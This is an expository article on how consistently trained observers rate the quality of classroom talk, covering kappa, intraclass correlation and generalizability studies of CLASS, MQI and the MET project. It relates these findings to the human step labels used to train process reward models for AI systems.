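# How Reliably Humans Rate the Quality of a Dialogue's Process: Evidence from Classroom Observation and Its Meaning for Step-Level Reward Labels

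## What does it mean to rate the process of a conversation?

In classroom observation, observers watch lessons and score them against a written rubric. School districts use the scores to evaluate and coach teachers, and researchers use them to study which kinds of teaching help pupils learn. Neither use works if the score depends mainly on who is watching, so education researchers have spent decades measuring how much observers agree. AI developers now face a similar problem because they train models on judgments of single steps in a dialogue or task, and many of those steps have no answer key.

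An invented exchange illustrates most of the difficulty of rating a conversation's process. A pupil has to add 1/2 and 1/3, and writes 2/5. The teacher asks how she got that, and the pupil explains that she added the tops and then the bottoms. The teacher asks, "Could you cut both into sixths first?" The pupil writes 3/6 + 2/6, and then 5/6.

One rater thinks this was good support because the teacher found out what the pupil was doing, gave one hint and left the arithmetic to her. Another rater thinks the teacher gave the answer away, because finding the common denominator was the whole problem, and the pupil still doesn't know why 2/5 (which is less than the 1/2 she started with) had to be wrong. Both raters heard the exchange correctly. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the same dispute, in which one expert codes a tutor's hint as effective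 scaffolding (temporary support that a learner can build on) and another codes it as giving away the answer. Thomas and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

### Process and outcome

The outcome of the exchange is easy to score, since the pupil wrote 5/6 and a program could mark it. The raters disagree about process quality, which is how well a conversation or task is conducted along the way, not how it turns out. Process quality and outcome don't always match. A teacher can get a correct answer onto the page by dictating it, while a patient teacher may run out of time with the pupil still wrong but much closer to understanding fractions. A test next month would be a better outcome measure, but many other things will have happened to the pupil by then, and her mark won't show which hint helped.

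Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, make the same distinction for language models, which developers can train on either the final result or each step of the reasoning. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete metric exists and process feedback elsewhere, and they name education as a field where the steps matter in their own right. They also point out that mathematics suits outcome feedback. A bad step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so scoring answers indirectly penalises bad steps. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Tutoring has a mild form of this problem, since a tutor can get a correct answer from a pupil most quickly by telling the pupil what it is.

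Researchers call a question about process a low-inference item if it needs very little interpretation, such as whether the teacher asked a question or how many words the pupil spoke. A high-inference item requires the rater to interpret what happened, such as whether feedback was good or whether the pupil followed it. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines high-inference practices as those for which observers must draw conclusions from many elements of the teaching at once. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a pupil's ten-second pause, which is easy to time but hard to classify as deep thought or distraction.

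People agree more easily on counts than on ratings of quality, but counting would leave out what the two raters disagree about in the fractions exchange. Both would record that the teacher asked two questions.

### Three instruments and the units they score

An observation instrument is a rubric with rules for applying it and, usually, training for raters. Much of the evidence on rater agreement comes from three of these instruments. The Gates Foundation's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), a report from a large American study of teacher evaluation, describes all three and stresses that they are not checklists, because observers need training and have to use judgment.

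The Classroom Assessment Scoring System, or CLASS, covers interaction between teachers and pupils in any subject. Robert Pianta, Karen La Paro and Bridget Hamre developed it at the University of Virginia. Its items fall under emotional support, classroom organisation and instructional support. Observers score each item from 1 to 7 for every 15-minute segment of a lesson, guided by written descriptions of low, middle and high performance. The hint about sixths would affect the score for "quality of feedback", along with everything else the teacher said to pupils in that segment.

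The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), which Heather Hill developed with colleagues at Harvard and the University of Michigan, is narrower. It covers the mathematics in a lesson but not general pedagogy or classroom climate. Observers score each item 1, 2 or 3 for every 7.5 minutes of the lesson. Some items require much more inference than others. According to Xu and colleagues, the score for "mathematical language" depends mainly on how densely the class uses technical terms, whereas "remediation of student errors and difficulties" requires observers to judge whether the teacher addressed the root of a misunderstanding or only corrected the procedure. Teachers get the top score on remediation if they address the roots of misunderstandings systematically and at length.

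By that standard the hint about sixths looks like a repair to the procedure, and the sceptical rater has the better case. A rubric exists largely to settle such disputes. The slides of *Introduction to MQI Training* report that some viewers of a short clip of a teacher comparing fractions called it really strong mathematics instruction, while others called it detrimental to pupils' progress. The trainers tell raters to "Take off your glasses, put on ours", meaning that they should set aside their own beliefs about good teaching where those conflict with the instrument. This helps raters agree, but it also leads them all to overlook whatever the rubric's designers left out. For example, the slides note that the designers built the MQI from American lessons and that important practices from other countries may be missing.

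Charlotte Danielson's Framework for Teaching applies to all academic subjects and has four levels, scored 1 to 4, which the Danielson Group's *2022 Framework for Teaching* (2022) labels unsatisfactory, basic, proficient and distinguished. Observers in the Gates Foundation study scored eight of its components and left out lesson planning and professional responsibilities, which a video of a lesson can't show. ASCD's *A Framework for Learning to Teach* illustrates the levels with pupils' participation in discussion. At the unsatisfactory level, a few students dominate. At the basic level, the teacher tries to engage everyone "with limited success". At the proficient level, the teacher succeeds, and at the distinguished level, the students themselves make sure everyone takes part. Two careful observers can easily disagree about how much success counts as limited, and therefore about whether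 to rate a discussion basic or proficient.

What a score means depends on the unit being rated. From smallest to largest, the units are the turn (one speaker's contribution before another speaker takes over), the segment, the lesson and the teacher, whose score averages over several lessons. *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (Wang and Demszky, 2023) uses American mathematics lessons that ran for 45 to 60 minutes. A CLASS segment takes up about a third or a quarter of one of these lessons, and an MQI segment about a seventh or an eighth. Larger units give the rater more evidence and reduce the effect of a single clumsy remark, but scores for smaller units show more precisely where a problem occurred.

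Small units have their own problem, which Thomas and colleagues call the linking problem. In their example, two coders mark the places where a pupil makes an error. One marks the pupil's wrong answer, and the other marks the tutor's "Not quite" a few seconds later. Both have noticed the same mistake, but a turn-by-turn comparison records two disagreements.

A classroom turn corresponds roughly to a step in AI training, a lesson to a whole conversation or task, and a teacher to the model. None of the three instruments scores single turns, so classroom findings apply more directly to ratings of longer stretches of dialogue than to ratings of steps.

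### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely two or more raters' scores of the same material match. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of units to which both raters gave the same score. It can mislead badly when the behaviour in question is rare. Suppose two raters watch 100 segments and note whether the teacher ever asks a pupil to justify an answer:

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent | Total |
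|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: present** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Rater A: absent** | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| **Total** | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 segments out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them ticks "present" only 7% of the time, and two people ticking at random at that rate would agree nearly as often. They would both say "present" in 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%, of segments and both say "absent" in 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86.5%. Chance alone yields 87% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

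κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low figure is fair because at least one rater saw the behaviour in 12 segments, but both saw it in only 2 of those. If the behaviour had been common, with 45 segments where both said "present", 45 where both said "absent" and the same 10 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

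By a common convention, kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and higher ones as "almost perfect". Thomas and colleagues argue against treating any such figure as a pass mark, because an acceptable kappa depends on how much inference the item needs and what the labels are for. Comparing kappas between a rare behaviour and a common one is also risky, since the same percentage of disagreements produced very different kappas in the example.

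Plain kappa also treats every miss alike. On the seven-point CLASS scale a 4 against a 5 counts as the same failure as a 1 against a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the distance between the scores, so that a gap of one point costs 1, a gap of two costs 4 and a gap of six costs 36:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

Choosing between plain and weighted kappa can reverse the conclusion about whether two raters agree. If rater A spreads scores evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B always gives one point more, they never give the same score, and plain kappa is −0.23. Weighted kappa is 0.71, because the average squared gap between their scores is 1, compared with 3.5 if the scores were paired at random. The raters rank the segments identically, but A has greater severity, the tendency to score lower than other raters on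 the same material. This difference matters if someone needs the scores themselves, but not if they need only the ranking.

### Reliability, random error and bias

Agreement concerns raters, while reliability concerns what the scores can tell apart. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored:

reliability = real variation / (real variation + unwanted variation)

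Reliability runs from 0 to 1. In the Gates Foundation study, observers score teachers, so the unwanted variation in scores includes differences between observers, between classes of pupils and between lessons. Researchers estimate each source's share separately, as a variance component. High agreement doesn't guarantee high reliability. If every teacher in a school deserves a 2 and every observer gives a 2, agreement is perfect but the scores don't distinguish one teacher from another.

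Errors in scores come in two forms. Random error scatters: one rater was tired, another missed a remark, and on a different day the mistakes would have fallen differently. Bias pushes scores in a consistent direction. A single rater's severity is a bias in that rater's own scores, but across a large pool of raters the harsh and the lenient tend to cancel. Shared bias, the error that raters have in common, doesn't cancel. If *b* is the shared bias, σ² is the variance of the errors that differ from rater to rater, and *n* raters make those errors independently, then

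expected squared error of the average score = b² + σ²/n

If raters share a bias of half a point and their individual errors are independent with a variance of 1, the expected squared error of their average rating is 1.25 with one rater, 0.50 with four and 0.29 with twenty-five. Adding more raters can't bring it below 0.25, the square of the shared bias, because averaging reduces only the individual errors.

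Agreement statistics can't detect the *b* in that formula, because they only compare raters with one another. Thomas and colleagues give the example of coders who define pupils' engagement as raising hands. These coders may agree almost perfectly, but they will all miss the pupil who is quietly absorbed. Reliability statistics can't detect *b* either. If every observer favours lively teachers, those teachers will score consistently higher, and the statistics will treat that difference as real variation.

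### Step labels and process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each step of an answer, a dialogue or an agent run (a series of actions an AI system takes to carry out a task). It learns from step labels, which are judgments of individual turns or steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a second model to predict those marks. Uesato and colleagues had annotators find the first major mistake, then labelled every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for the resulting scores. Developers can generate many candidate answers and keep the one whose steps score best, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement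 learning, so that training makes high-scoring steps more likely.

Where an answer key exists, a computer can produce step labels without a human rater. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd. It takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, and scores the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If seven out of ten attempts reach it, the step scores 0.7.

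This works only when the task has a known answer, and tasks in non-verifiable domains don't. In tutoring, for example, a pupil's correct answer doesn't show that the hint was good. Sound advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and the person who took it may never report back. The merit of a proposed AI safety experiment may take years to become clear, if it ever does. In these domains the labels have to come from people, or from models that apply people's criteria. Yang and colleagues describe such models' scores as proxies for the real objective. Human disagreement then also sets a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach against imperfect labels.

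*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that step labels are costly, and are hard to even define when the correctness of an intermediate step is ambiguous. Some steps in mathematics are ambiguous too, and Lightman and colleagues needed their neutral label for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. Still, their labellers mostly checked whether a line of algebra was right. A step label for the hint about sixths, by contrast, is a high-inference score on a single turn, and the two raters who watched that exchange would give the reward model opposite labels for it.

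## How often do trained observers agree about classroom talk?

Trained observers agree modestly when they score the quality of a stretch of classroom talk, but they agree very well when they label what a teacher did in a single sentence. Most of the recent kappas and correlations for quality scores fall between 0.2 and 0.5, whereas kappas for sentence labels can exceed 0.9. Part of the gap is real, because judging quality takes more inference. The rest comes from differences in what researchers score and what they count as agreement.

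### Scoring the quality of a segment

*Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (Hou, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) reports rater agreement on three aspects of talk in 92 German mathematics lessons on quadratic equations. The lessons were divided into 367 segments of about 16 minutes each. For each lesson, two raters chosen at random from a trained group of 14 independently scored every segment from 1 to 4 on each aspect. Hou and colleagues then computed quadratic weighted kappa between each rater and the others who had scored the same segments, and averaged the results across raters.

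| Aspect | What raters judge | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of discourse | Whether the teacher controls the talk or students contribute detailed ideas | 0.507 |
| Questioning | How much thinking the teacher's questions demand | 0.228 |
| Explanations | How deeply teacher and students justify the mathematics | 0.241 |
| Average | | 0.326 |

A kappa of 0.228 is low, meaning that the average squared gap between two raters' scores was still about 77% of what chance would produce. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference in agreement between the aspects to how much raters must infer, because it is easier to tell who is running the conversation than to judge how demanding a question was. Another of their results fits this explanation. A model given only the audio came close to human agreement on the nature of discourse (0.465) but not on questioning (0.163). A listener can hear who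 talks and for how long without understanding much of the mathematics.

American raters using the MQI did little better, although they had unusually careful preparation. The National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) recruited 63 people with a background in mathematics to score videos of fourth- and fifth-grade lessons. They had to pass a certification exam and met every two weeks to calibrate their scoring. At least two raters scored each lesson, segment by segment, on 13 three-point items. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) recalculated their agreement by comparing each rater with one randomly chosen colleague, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The statistic was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the material in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

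The correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.47. Raters agreed most on whether the class used multiple solution methods (0.47) and on links between mathematical representations (0.41). A second method on the board is fairly easy to notice. They agreed less on the remediation of students' errors (0.32), the item that would cover the hint about sixths, and on teachers' explanations (0.27). These figures probably describe single segments rather than whole lessons, because raters were chosen at random for each segment, according to a footnote in the longer first version of the paper, Hardy's *All that Glitters* (2024).

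Raters agreed least on two items, "lack of clarity" (0.21) and "developing generalisations" (0.19). For "lack of clarity", the training materials tell raters to ask what the teacher was trying to say mathematically, so raters have to guess the teacher's intention. The item also mixes muddled mathematics with muddled instructions. The rubric's example is a teacher who asks how much TV people watch in the US when the students are supposed to graph how many TVs there are. For "developing generalisations", raters almost never gave the top score, which leaves them few clear cases to agree on. The top score made up less than 1% of the labels that Hardy used to train models.

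Finnish observers using CLASS also had trouble rating instruction consistently. In *Investigating applicability of ratings of indicators of the CLASS Pre-K instrument* (Pakarinen, Malmberg and colleagues, 2023), pairs of observers visited the kindergarten and first-grade classes of 48 teachers. Each pair watched for 20 minutes, then spent 10 minutes independently scoring, from 1 to 7, 56 indicators, which are the specific behaviours behind the main CLASS items. The paper reports 21 pairs and 838 segments, but the teachers averaged 8.7 segments each, so the 838 seems to count each segment twice, once per observer.

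The table compares the three CLASS domains. Its last two columns are averages of the figures that Pakarinen and colleagues give for individual indicators.

| Domain | Variation in scores due to observers | Scores within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 6.5% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Classroom organisation | 6.3% | 83% | 0.37 |
| Instructional support | 14.9% | 74% | 0.37 |

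Pakarinen and colleagues conclude that observers disagreed most about instructional support, and the first two columns support this. Observers differed much more in severity in that domain, especially on "feedback loops", where they accounted for 32% of the variation. But the weighted kappas are nearly identical across domains. Scores for emotional support were often bunched together, so observers could score within a point of each other without distinguishing one classroom from another. In the extreme case, "severe negativity", observers were within one point 98% of the time, but kappa was only 0.08, presumably because hardly any teacher was severely negative. On "providing hints", the indicator closest to the dispute in the fractions exchange, observers were within one point 74% of the time and kappa was 0.36.

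The highest recent agreement on quality scores comes from Hong Kong preschools. Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *I Code or AI Code*, had eight raters score 15- to 20-minute videos on the ten CLASS dimensions. After two days of training, the raters scored two batches of five videos, with individual feedback and a discussion with the trainer after each batch. Two randomly assigned raters then independently scored each of the remaining 77 videos. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.672 to 0.861.

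It isn't clear whom these kappas compare, because the paper calls them reliability "among the human raters" and, in the same sentence, describes them as agreement with a certified trainer. The double scoring makes a comparison between raters more likely. Agreement with a trainer would instead show that the raters had learned one person's standard. The material was also easier than usual, since Fong and colleagues chose videos with clear sound and favoured classrooms with a single teacher, a preference that excluded 83% of the videos.

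Pooling scores across dimensions may have raised the kappas further. Fong and colleagues don't give separate human kappas for the ten dimensions, but in their comparison of human and AI scores, the pooled weighted kappa was 0.681 while the correlations on single dimensions ran from 0.03 to 0.44. Pooling can raise kappa because the dimensions have very different typical scores. Human raters averaged 6.96 out of 7 for the absence of a negative climate and 2.43 for concept development. With the averages and spreads in this study, two raters who knew only the usual score for each dimension and scattered their scores randomly around it would reach a pooled quadratic weighted kappa of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, even though they would agree only by chance about which classrooms were better.

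### Labelling single turns

Researchers get much higher agreement when they ask annotators to identify "talk moves". The moves come from Accountable Talk, an approach to class discussion that gives students phrases for explaining, agreeing, disagreeing and justifying. For *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (2021), annotators labelled about 115,000 teacher sentences from 501 transcripts of school mathematics lessons, marking each sentence as one of six moves or as "none". Cohen's kappa was above 0.90 for every move, both when labelling began and midway through.

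The definitions largely explain this. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025), which uses 63 transcripts from the same dataset, defines restating as repeating a student's contribution verbatim and revoicing as rephrasing a student's idea in academic language. Pressing for reasoning means eliciting an explanation. An annotator can usually tell whether a teacher restated something by reading the student's previous sentence.

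In the fractions exchange, the teacher's question about how the pupil got 2/5 presses for reasoning, and the two raters who disagreed about the lesson would both label it that way without having to decide whether the hint about sixths came too early. A teacher who asks "why?" after every answer and then moves on would get as many labels as one who asks it just when a pupil's misunderstanding surfaces. Hou and colleagues similarly object that labels on single utterances miss how a discussion develops over a longer stretch, and that telling teachers how often they asked questions does little to help them improve.

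Talk moves carry some information about quality. Demszky and Hill (2022), in *The NCTE Transcripts*, trained a model on turn-level labels of similar moves and found that the moves correlated with better observation scores and learning outcomes. But this correlation doesn't show that every instance of a move is good, since good teachers may both press for reasoning more often and choose better moments to do it.

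A step label on one turn of an AI dialogue resembles a talk-move code. Agreement above 0.90 may be a realistic target if the label records whether the assistant asked a clarifying question. But a rater who labels whether asking was a good idea has to make the kind of judgment that German raters made about questioning, while seeing less of the conversation.

Even talk-move coding doesn't always produce such high agreement. *Measuring Five Accountable Talk Moves to Improve Instruction at Scale* (2023) covers online programming lessons taught in small groups. Six annotators labelled 2,503 instructor utterances, some as long as 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their raw agreement was highest (97%) for "connecting", the rarest of the five moves, and lowest (81%) for "adding on", the most common.

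Most of that difference is due to chance agreement, which is about 92% for connecting and about 63% for adding on, because annotators marked connecting only 4% of the time and adding on 25% of the time. The kappas are roughly 0.61 for connecting and 0.49 for adding on, both far below the TalkMoves figures. The longer unit may be one reason, since annotators have more to weigh in an utterance of several sentences than in a single sentence.

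### Where an event starts and ends

Annotators in both talk-move projects received text that was already divided up. Observers who mark events in a continuous recording must also agree on where each event starts and ends. In Eastern Washington University's *Final Consensus of Reliability*, a small project with classroom videos, observers averaged 81% agreement. On one code, "Student uses Teacher", they mostly agreed about when an event began but not about how long it lasted.

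The measured agreement between two observers depends on how the researcher calculates it. Suppose both observers mark the start of an event when a pupil goes to the teacher for help. One ends the event 40 seconds later, when the teacher stops talking, and the other ends it after 80 seconds, when the pupil starts writing again. If the researcher compares starting points, the observers agree perfectly. If the researcher counts only the time that at least one observer marked, they agree on 40 of 80 seconds, or 50%. Over a five-minute clip with no other events, they agree on 260 of 300 seconds, or 87%, because the time that neither observer marked also counts as agreement.

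Disagreements about starting points can lower measured agreement even more, as in the linking problem, where a strict comparison shows no agreement. Researchers can allow some tolerance, for example by treating two marks as the same event if they fall within ten seconds of each other. This helps with small differences in timing, but a wide tolerance will also match marks that refer to different events.

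Fixed segments avoid the argument, but they create a smaller problem at the edges. A pupil may make an error in the last minute of one segment and receive help at the start of the next. A rater who scores the first segment on its own will see an error that nobody addressed. The problem grows when researchers match the scores to text. The NCTE transcripts have no timestamps, so Hardy divided each one into equal parts to line it up with the scored segments. As a result, some words near the edges were probably given the score for a neighbouring segment.

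The log of an agent run is usually already divided into steps, but raters can still disagree about which step contains the mistake. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and deletes the wrong record at step 9, one rater may mark down step 3 and another step 9, even though both understand what went wrong.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Researchers often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, and they use various statistics for each. Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones (*Exploring Differences in Measurement and Reporting of Classroom Observation Inter-Rater Reliability*, 2018) searched ten years of two leading journals, one in mathematics education and one in reading, and found 17 studies that used classroom observation scores in statistical analyses. Only three of the eight mathematics studies reported how consistently observers scored at the end of training. Two reported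 80% agreement, and the third an intraclass correlation of 0.80.

Those numbers measure different things, even though they look alike. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between classrooms rather than between raters of the same classroom. The two measures can differ widely in a single dataset. Pakarinen and colleagues report an overall intraclass correlation of 0.97, which they call excellent, and an average weighted kappa of 0.37. They don't explain how they arrived at the 0.97. When they compared observers on each dimension separately, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 in kindergarten and from 0.40 to 0.96 in first grade.

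Counting near misses as agreement also makes a large difference. The CLASS manual accepts observers whose scores fall within one point of each other 80% of the time, and chance can come close to that. If two observers choose at random among 3, 4 and 5, seven of the nine possible pairs are within one point, which is 78%. In one earlier CLASS study that Pakarinen and colleagues cite, observers scored within one point of each other 72% to 89% of the time, while in another, conducted in kindergartens, they gave identical scores only 37% of the time on average. The two measures are easy to confuse in the Finnish paper's tables, because the column headed "average exact agreement" contains the within-one-point figures.

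Correlations, intraclass correlations and kappas depend partly on how much the classrooms in the sample differ. Suppose each rater's score is the lesson's real quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The correlation between two raters then equals the reliability of a single rater's scores, which is the variance in real quality divided by the total variance. If the lessons differ a lot and real quality has a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the lessons are much alike and that variance is 0.25, the correlation is 0.20, even though the raters are just as careful. This is one reason why a low figure doesn't necessarily mean bad observers, and why Hill, Charalambous and Kraft argued in 2012 that rater agreement isn't enough to judge an observation system. The German lessons all covered one topic, which may have narrowed their range. But this could explain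 why the same raters did so much better on the nature of discourse than on questioning only if the lessons differed far more in the nature of their discourse.

Raters' discussions before and after scoring also matter. At Eastern Washington University, the codes with the strongest agreement were the most common ones and the ones observers had negotiated most heavily. Discussing practice material is legitimate training and can teach raters to apply a definition in the same way. But if raters discuss the same material that the agreement figure covers, the figure is misleading because it partly measures how well they negotiate. Discussion also has limits, since the MQI raters calibrated every two weeks and their rank correlations still didn't exceed 0.47 on any item.

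Wilhelm and colleagues note that some researchers compare raters with an expert whose scores count as correct, while others compare raters with one another. Training programmes commonly require 60% to 80% agreement with an expert. Researchers tend to treat 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough whichever agreement statistic they use, but Wilhelm and colleagues could find no clear origin for either cutoff, even after asking methodologists and searching statistics textbooks.

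Wilhelm and colleagues then ran simulations to see how much disagreement between raters damages research results. When raters gave identical scores less often, the correlation between observation scores and an outcome such as pupils' achievement fell only slightly. The size of the gaps between raters' scores had a much stronger effect. Two raters who often differ by one point may therefore do less harm than two who usually match but occasionally differ by three, even though the second pair agrees exactly more often. They recommend that researchers report the agreement figure, not just that it passed a threshold, and add a measure of whether raters rank classrooms consistently.

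## How many raters and lessons does a dependable score need?

The number of raters and lessons needed depends on whether the score is for a teacher or a single stretch of talk. Researchers who want to rank teachers can usually reach a reliability of about 0.65 with four lessons per teacher, if a different rater scores each lesson. A score for one 16-minute stretch of talk can't be averaged over other lessons, and reaching 0.80 may take from 4 to 14 raters, depending on the item.

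Agreement statistics compare raters but don't account for the choice of lesson, so they can't produce numbers like these. A teacher might look excellent in a lesson on fractions and ordinary in one on long division, even if every rater agreed about both. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, accounts for both raters and lessons. It estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the scores, then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more lessons or raters.

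### Where the variation in one set of scores came from

Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, applied the theory to the MQI, the mathematics instrument with 7.5-minute segments. They picked eight middle-school teachers with different levels of mathematical knowledge and took three videotaped lessons from each. Ten graduate students and former teachers attended a two-day training session. The nine who passed the certification exam each scored all 24 lessons, segment by segment.

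Hill and colleagues averaged each rater's scores over the six to eight segments of a lesson. They also averaged five items, including explanations and mathematical language, into one score for the "richness" of the mathematics. Because every rater scored every lesson, the researchers could split the variation in richness scores into five parts.

| Source | Share of variation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
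| Teachers | 42.5% | Some teachers' lessons are richer than others', whoever watches |
| Lessons | 10.5% | The same teacher's lessons differ from one another |
| Raters | 6.2% | Some raters are harsher than others with everyone |
| Teacher-by-rater | 7.8% | A rater is unusually kind or harsh to one teacher |
| Residual | 33.0% | Raters disagree about a particular lesson, plus anything unexplained |

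Differences in raters' general severity account for little of this. Most rater error is in the residual, where one rater prefers a teacher's Monday lesson and another prefers Wednesday's. Researchers can correct for a rater who always scores half a point low, but they can only reduce these lesson-specific disagreements by averaging over many ratings.

### From variance shares to reliability

Suppose a district wants to rank its teachers, and the same raters score all of them. The reliability of the ranking is

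relative reliability = T / (T + L/n₁ + TR/n₂ + E/(n₁ × n₂))

where T, L, TR and E are the shares for teachers, lessons, teacher-by-rater and residual, n₁ is the number of lessons per teacher and n₂ is the number of raters who score each lesson. More lessons shrink the lesson term, more raters shrink the teacher-by-rater term, and both shrink the residual. With one lesson and one rater, nothing shrinks:

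42.5 / (42.5 + 10.5 + 7.8 + 33.0) = 0.45

With three lessons and two raters, the result is much better:

42.5 / (42.5 + 3.5 + 3.9 + 5.5) = 0.77

The formula leaves out the raters' general severity because a harsh rater who scores everyone lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. But severity matters if the district makes an absolute decision, such as giving tenure to every teacher who scores above 2. The denominator then needs another term, R/n₂, where R is the share for raters. For three lessons and two raters, this adds 3.1, and reliability falls to 0.73.

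The drop is much larger for student participation, another part of the MQI. Differences in rater severity made up 28.6% of the variation in those scores, and reliability for the same three lessons and two raters falls from 0.81 for rankings to 0.60 for absolute decisions. Hill and colleagues estimate that getting back to 0.81 would take at least three more raters per lesson and three more lessons per teacher.

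Differences in rater severity also distort rankings when different teachers have different raters, as is normal in schools, where each principal observes only their own staff. A teacher with a harsh principal then looks worse than an equally good teacher with a more lenient one, and nobody can tell from the scores whether the teaching was worse or the principal was harsher.

Researchers call the first step, estimating the variance shares, a generalizability study. The second step, trying out different numbers of lessons and raters, is called a decision study. It is useful because the same amount of scoring can produce quite different reliabilities. The first three figures below come from Hill and colleagues, and the last follows from their variance shares if the same four raters score every teacher.

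| How four scores per teacher are spread | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|
| One lesson, four raters | 0.67 |
| Four lessons, one rater for all of them | 0.69 |
| Two lessons, two raters for both | 0.71 |
| Four lessons, a different rater for each | 0.77 |

Spreading scores across both lessons and raters works best because each new score then reduces every kind of error. With an unlimited number of raters on one lesson, the reliability of the ranking would reach only 42.5/(42.5 + 10.5), or 0.80, because one lesson may not be typical of the teacher. With one rater watching an unlimited number of lessons, it would reach 0.84, because that rater's personal view of each teacher would never average out.

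Hill and colleagues settled on three lessons and two raters as the best design for research, because a fourth lesson added little. They also tested having raters watch only the first 30 minutes of a lesson. This made almost no difference to the reliability of richness scores, but for student participation, the reliability of one lesson with one rater fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Shorter viewing can therefore be adequate for one aspect of teaching but not another, even with the same raters and videos.

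### Items with high agreement that don't distinguish teachers

The same analysis shows that rater agreement alone is a poor guide to which items to keep. Researchers often want raters to give matching scores at least 80% of the time. The MQI items for major mathematical errors (85%) and developing generalisations (83%) both met that threshold. But differences between teachers accounted for only 13% of the variation in scores for major errors and none of the variation for developing generalisations.

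Mathematical language had only 55% agreement and would have failed. Yet 42% of the variation in its scores came from differences between teachers, which made it the strongest item in the richness group. Hill and colleagues attribute the two high figures to the rarity of those behaviours, which inflates percent agreement. Dense mathematical language varies a lot from teacher to teacher, which gives raters more chances to disagree but also real differences to measure.

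A third item, on mathematical representations, had 69% agreement and a teacher share below 1%. Hill and colleagues dropped it, partly because raters found it hard to score. If they had selected items by agreement, they would have dropped mathematical language first.

The Gates Foundation also warns that designers who aim for agreement between raters have an incentive to fill the rubric with items that take no judgment, such as whether class started on time or whether the teacher wore a tie. Anyone writing instructions for step labels has the same incentive.

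Low agreement on an item costs money because the item needs more ratings to produce a dependable score. The generalizability study distinguishes items that need more raters from items that would stay unreliable however many raters scored them.

### Results from larger studies

A sample of eight hand-picked teachers can't show how reliable observation scores are in general. The larger Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Gates Foundation, covered 1,333 teachers in six American school districts. Its partners trained more than 900 raters, who scored 7,491 videos. The project used CLASS, the Framework for Teaching and the MQI, along with PLATO for English lessons and UTOP for mathematics. It estimated the variance shares from a subset of lessons that had more than one rater.

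| Instrument | Teachers | Lessons | Raters' severity | Residual | Reliability with four lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | 31% | 27% | 8% | 34% | 0.63 |
| Framework for Teaching | 37% | 10% | 6% | 43% | 0.67 |
| MQI | 14% | 26% | 13% | 48% | 0.39 |
| PLATO | 34% | 20% | 10% | 36% | 0.67 |
| UTOP | 30% | 15% | 3% | 53% | 0.63 |

The remaining 4% for the Framework comes from differences between a teacher's classes of pupils, which mattered very little for any instrument. The column for teachers is also the reliability of one lesson scored by one rater, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. With four lessons, each scored by a different rater, four of the five instruments reached a reliability of about 0.65.

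As with the richness scores, differences in raters' general severity added little error, while the residual added a lot. In its shorter brief, the Gates Foundation warns against taking small differences in severity as a sign that raters agreed. Two raters can give the same average score over a hundred lessons and still disagree about most of them. The project had also tested these raters carefully. About 23% of trainees failed certification, and those who passed could start each shift only after correctly scoring a few pre-scored videos.

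The MQI was far less reliable in the MET project than in the study by Hill and colleagues. For richness, a single lesson scored by one rater had a reliability of 0.08 in the MET project, compared with 0.45 in the earlier study. Several differences probably contributed. Hill and colleagues chose teachers who were likely to differ and averaged five separate items, while the MET project used a shortened MQI with one overall score for richness. More than 70% of the MET lessons got the lowest score, which left little variation between teachers for raters to detect. MQI raters also reported trouble reading the board in about 20% of the videos, though different raters rarely reported it for the same videos.

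The figures of 0.45 and 0.08 are for nominally the same quality on nominally the same instrument, which is a good reason not to apply one project's reliability figure to another. Reliability depends on the rubric, raters, material and scoring plan together.

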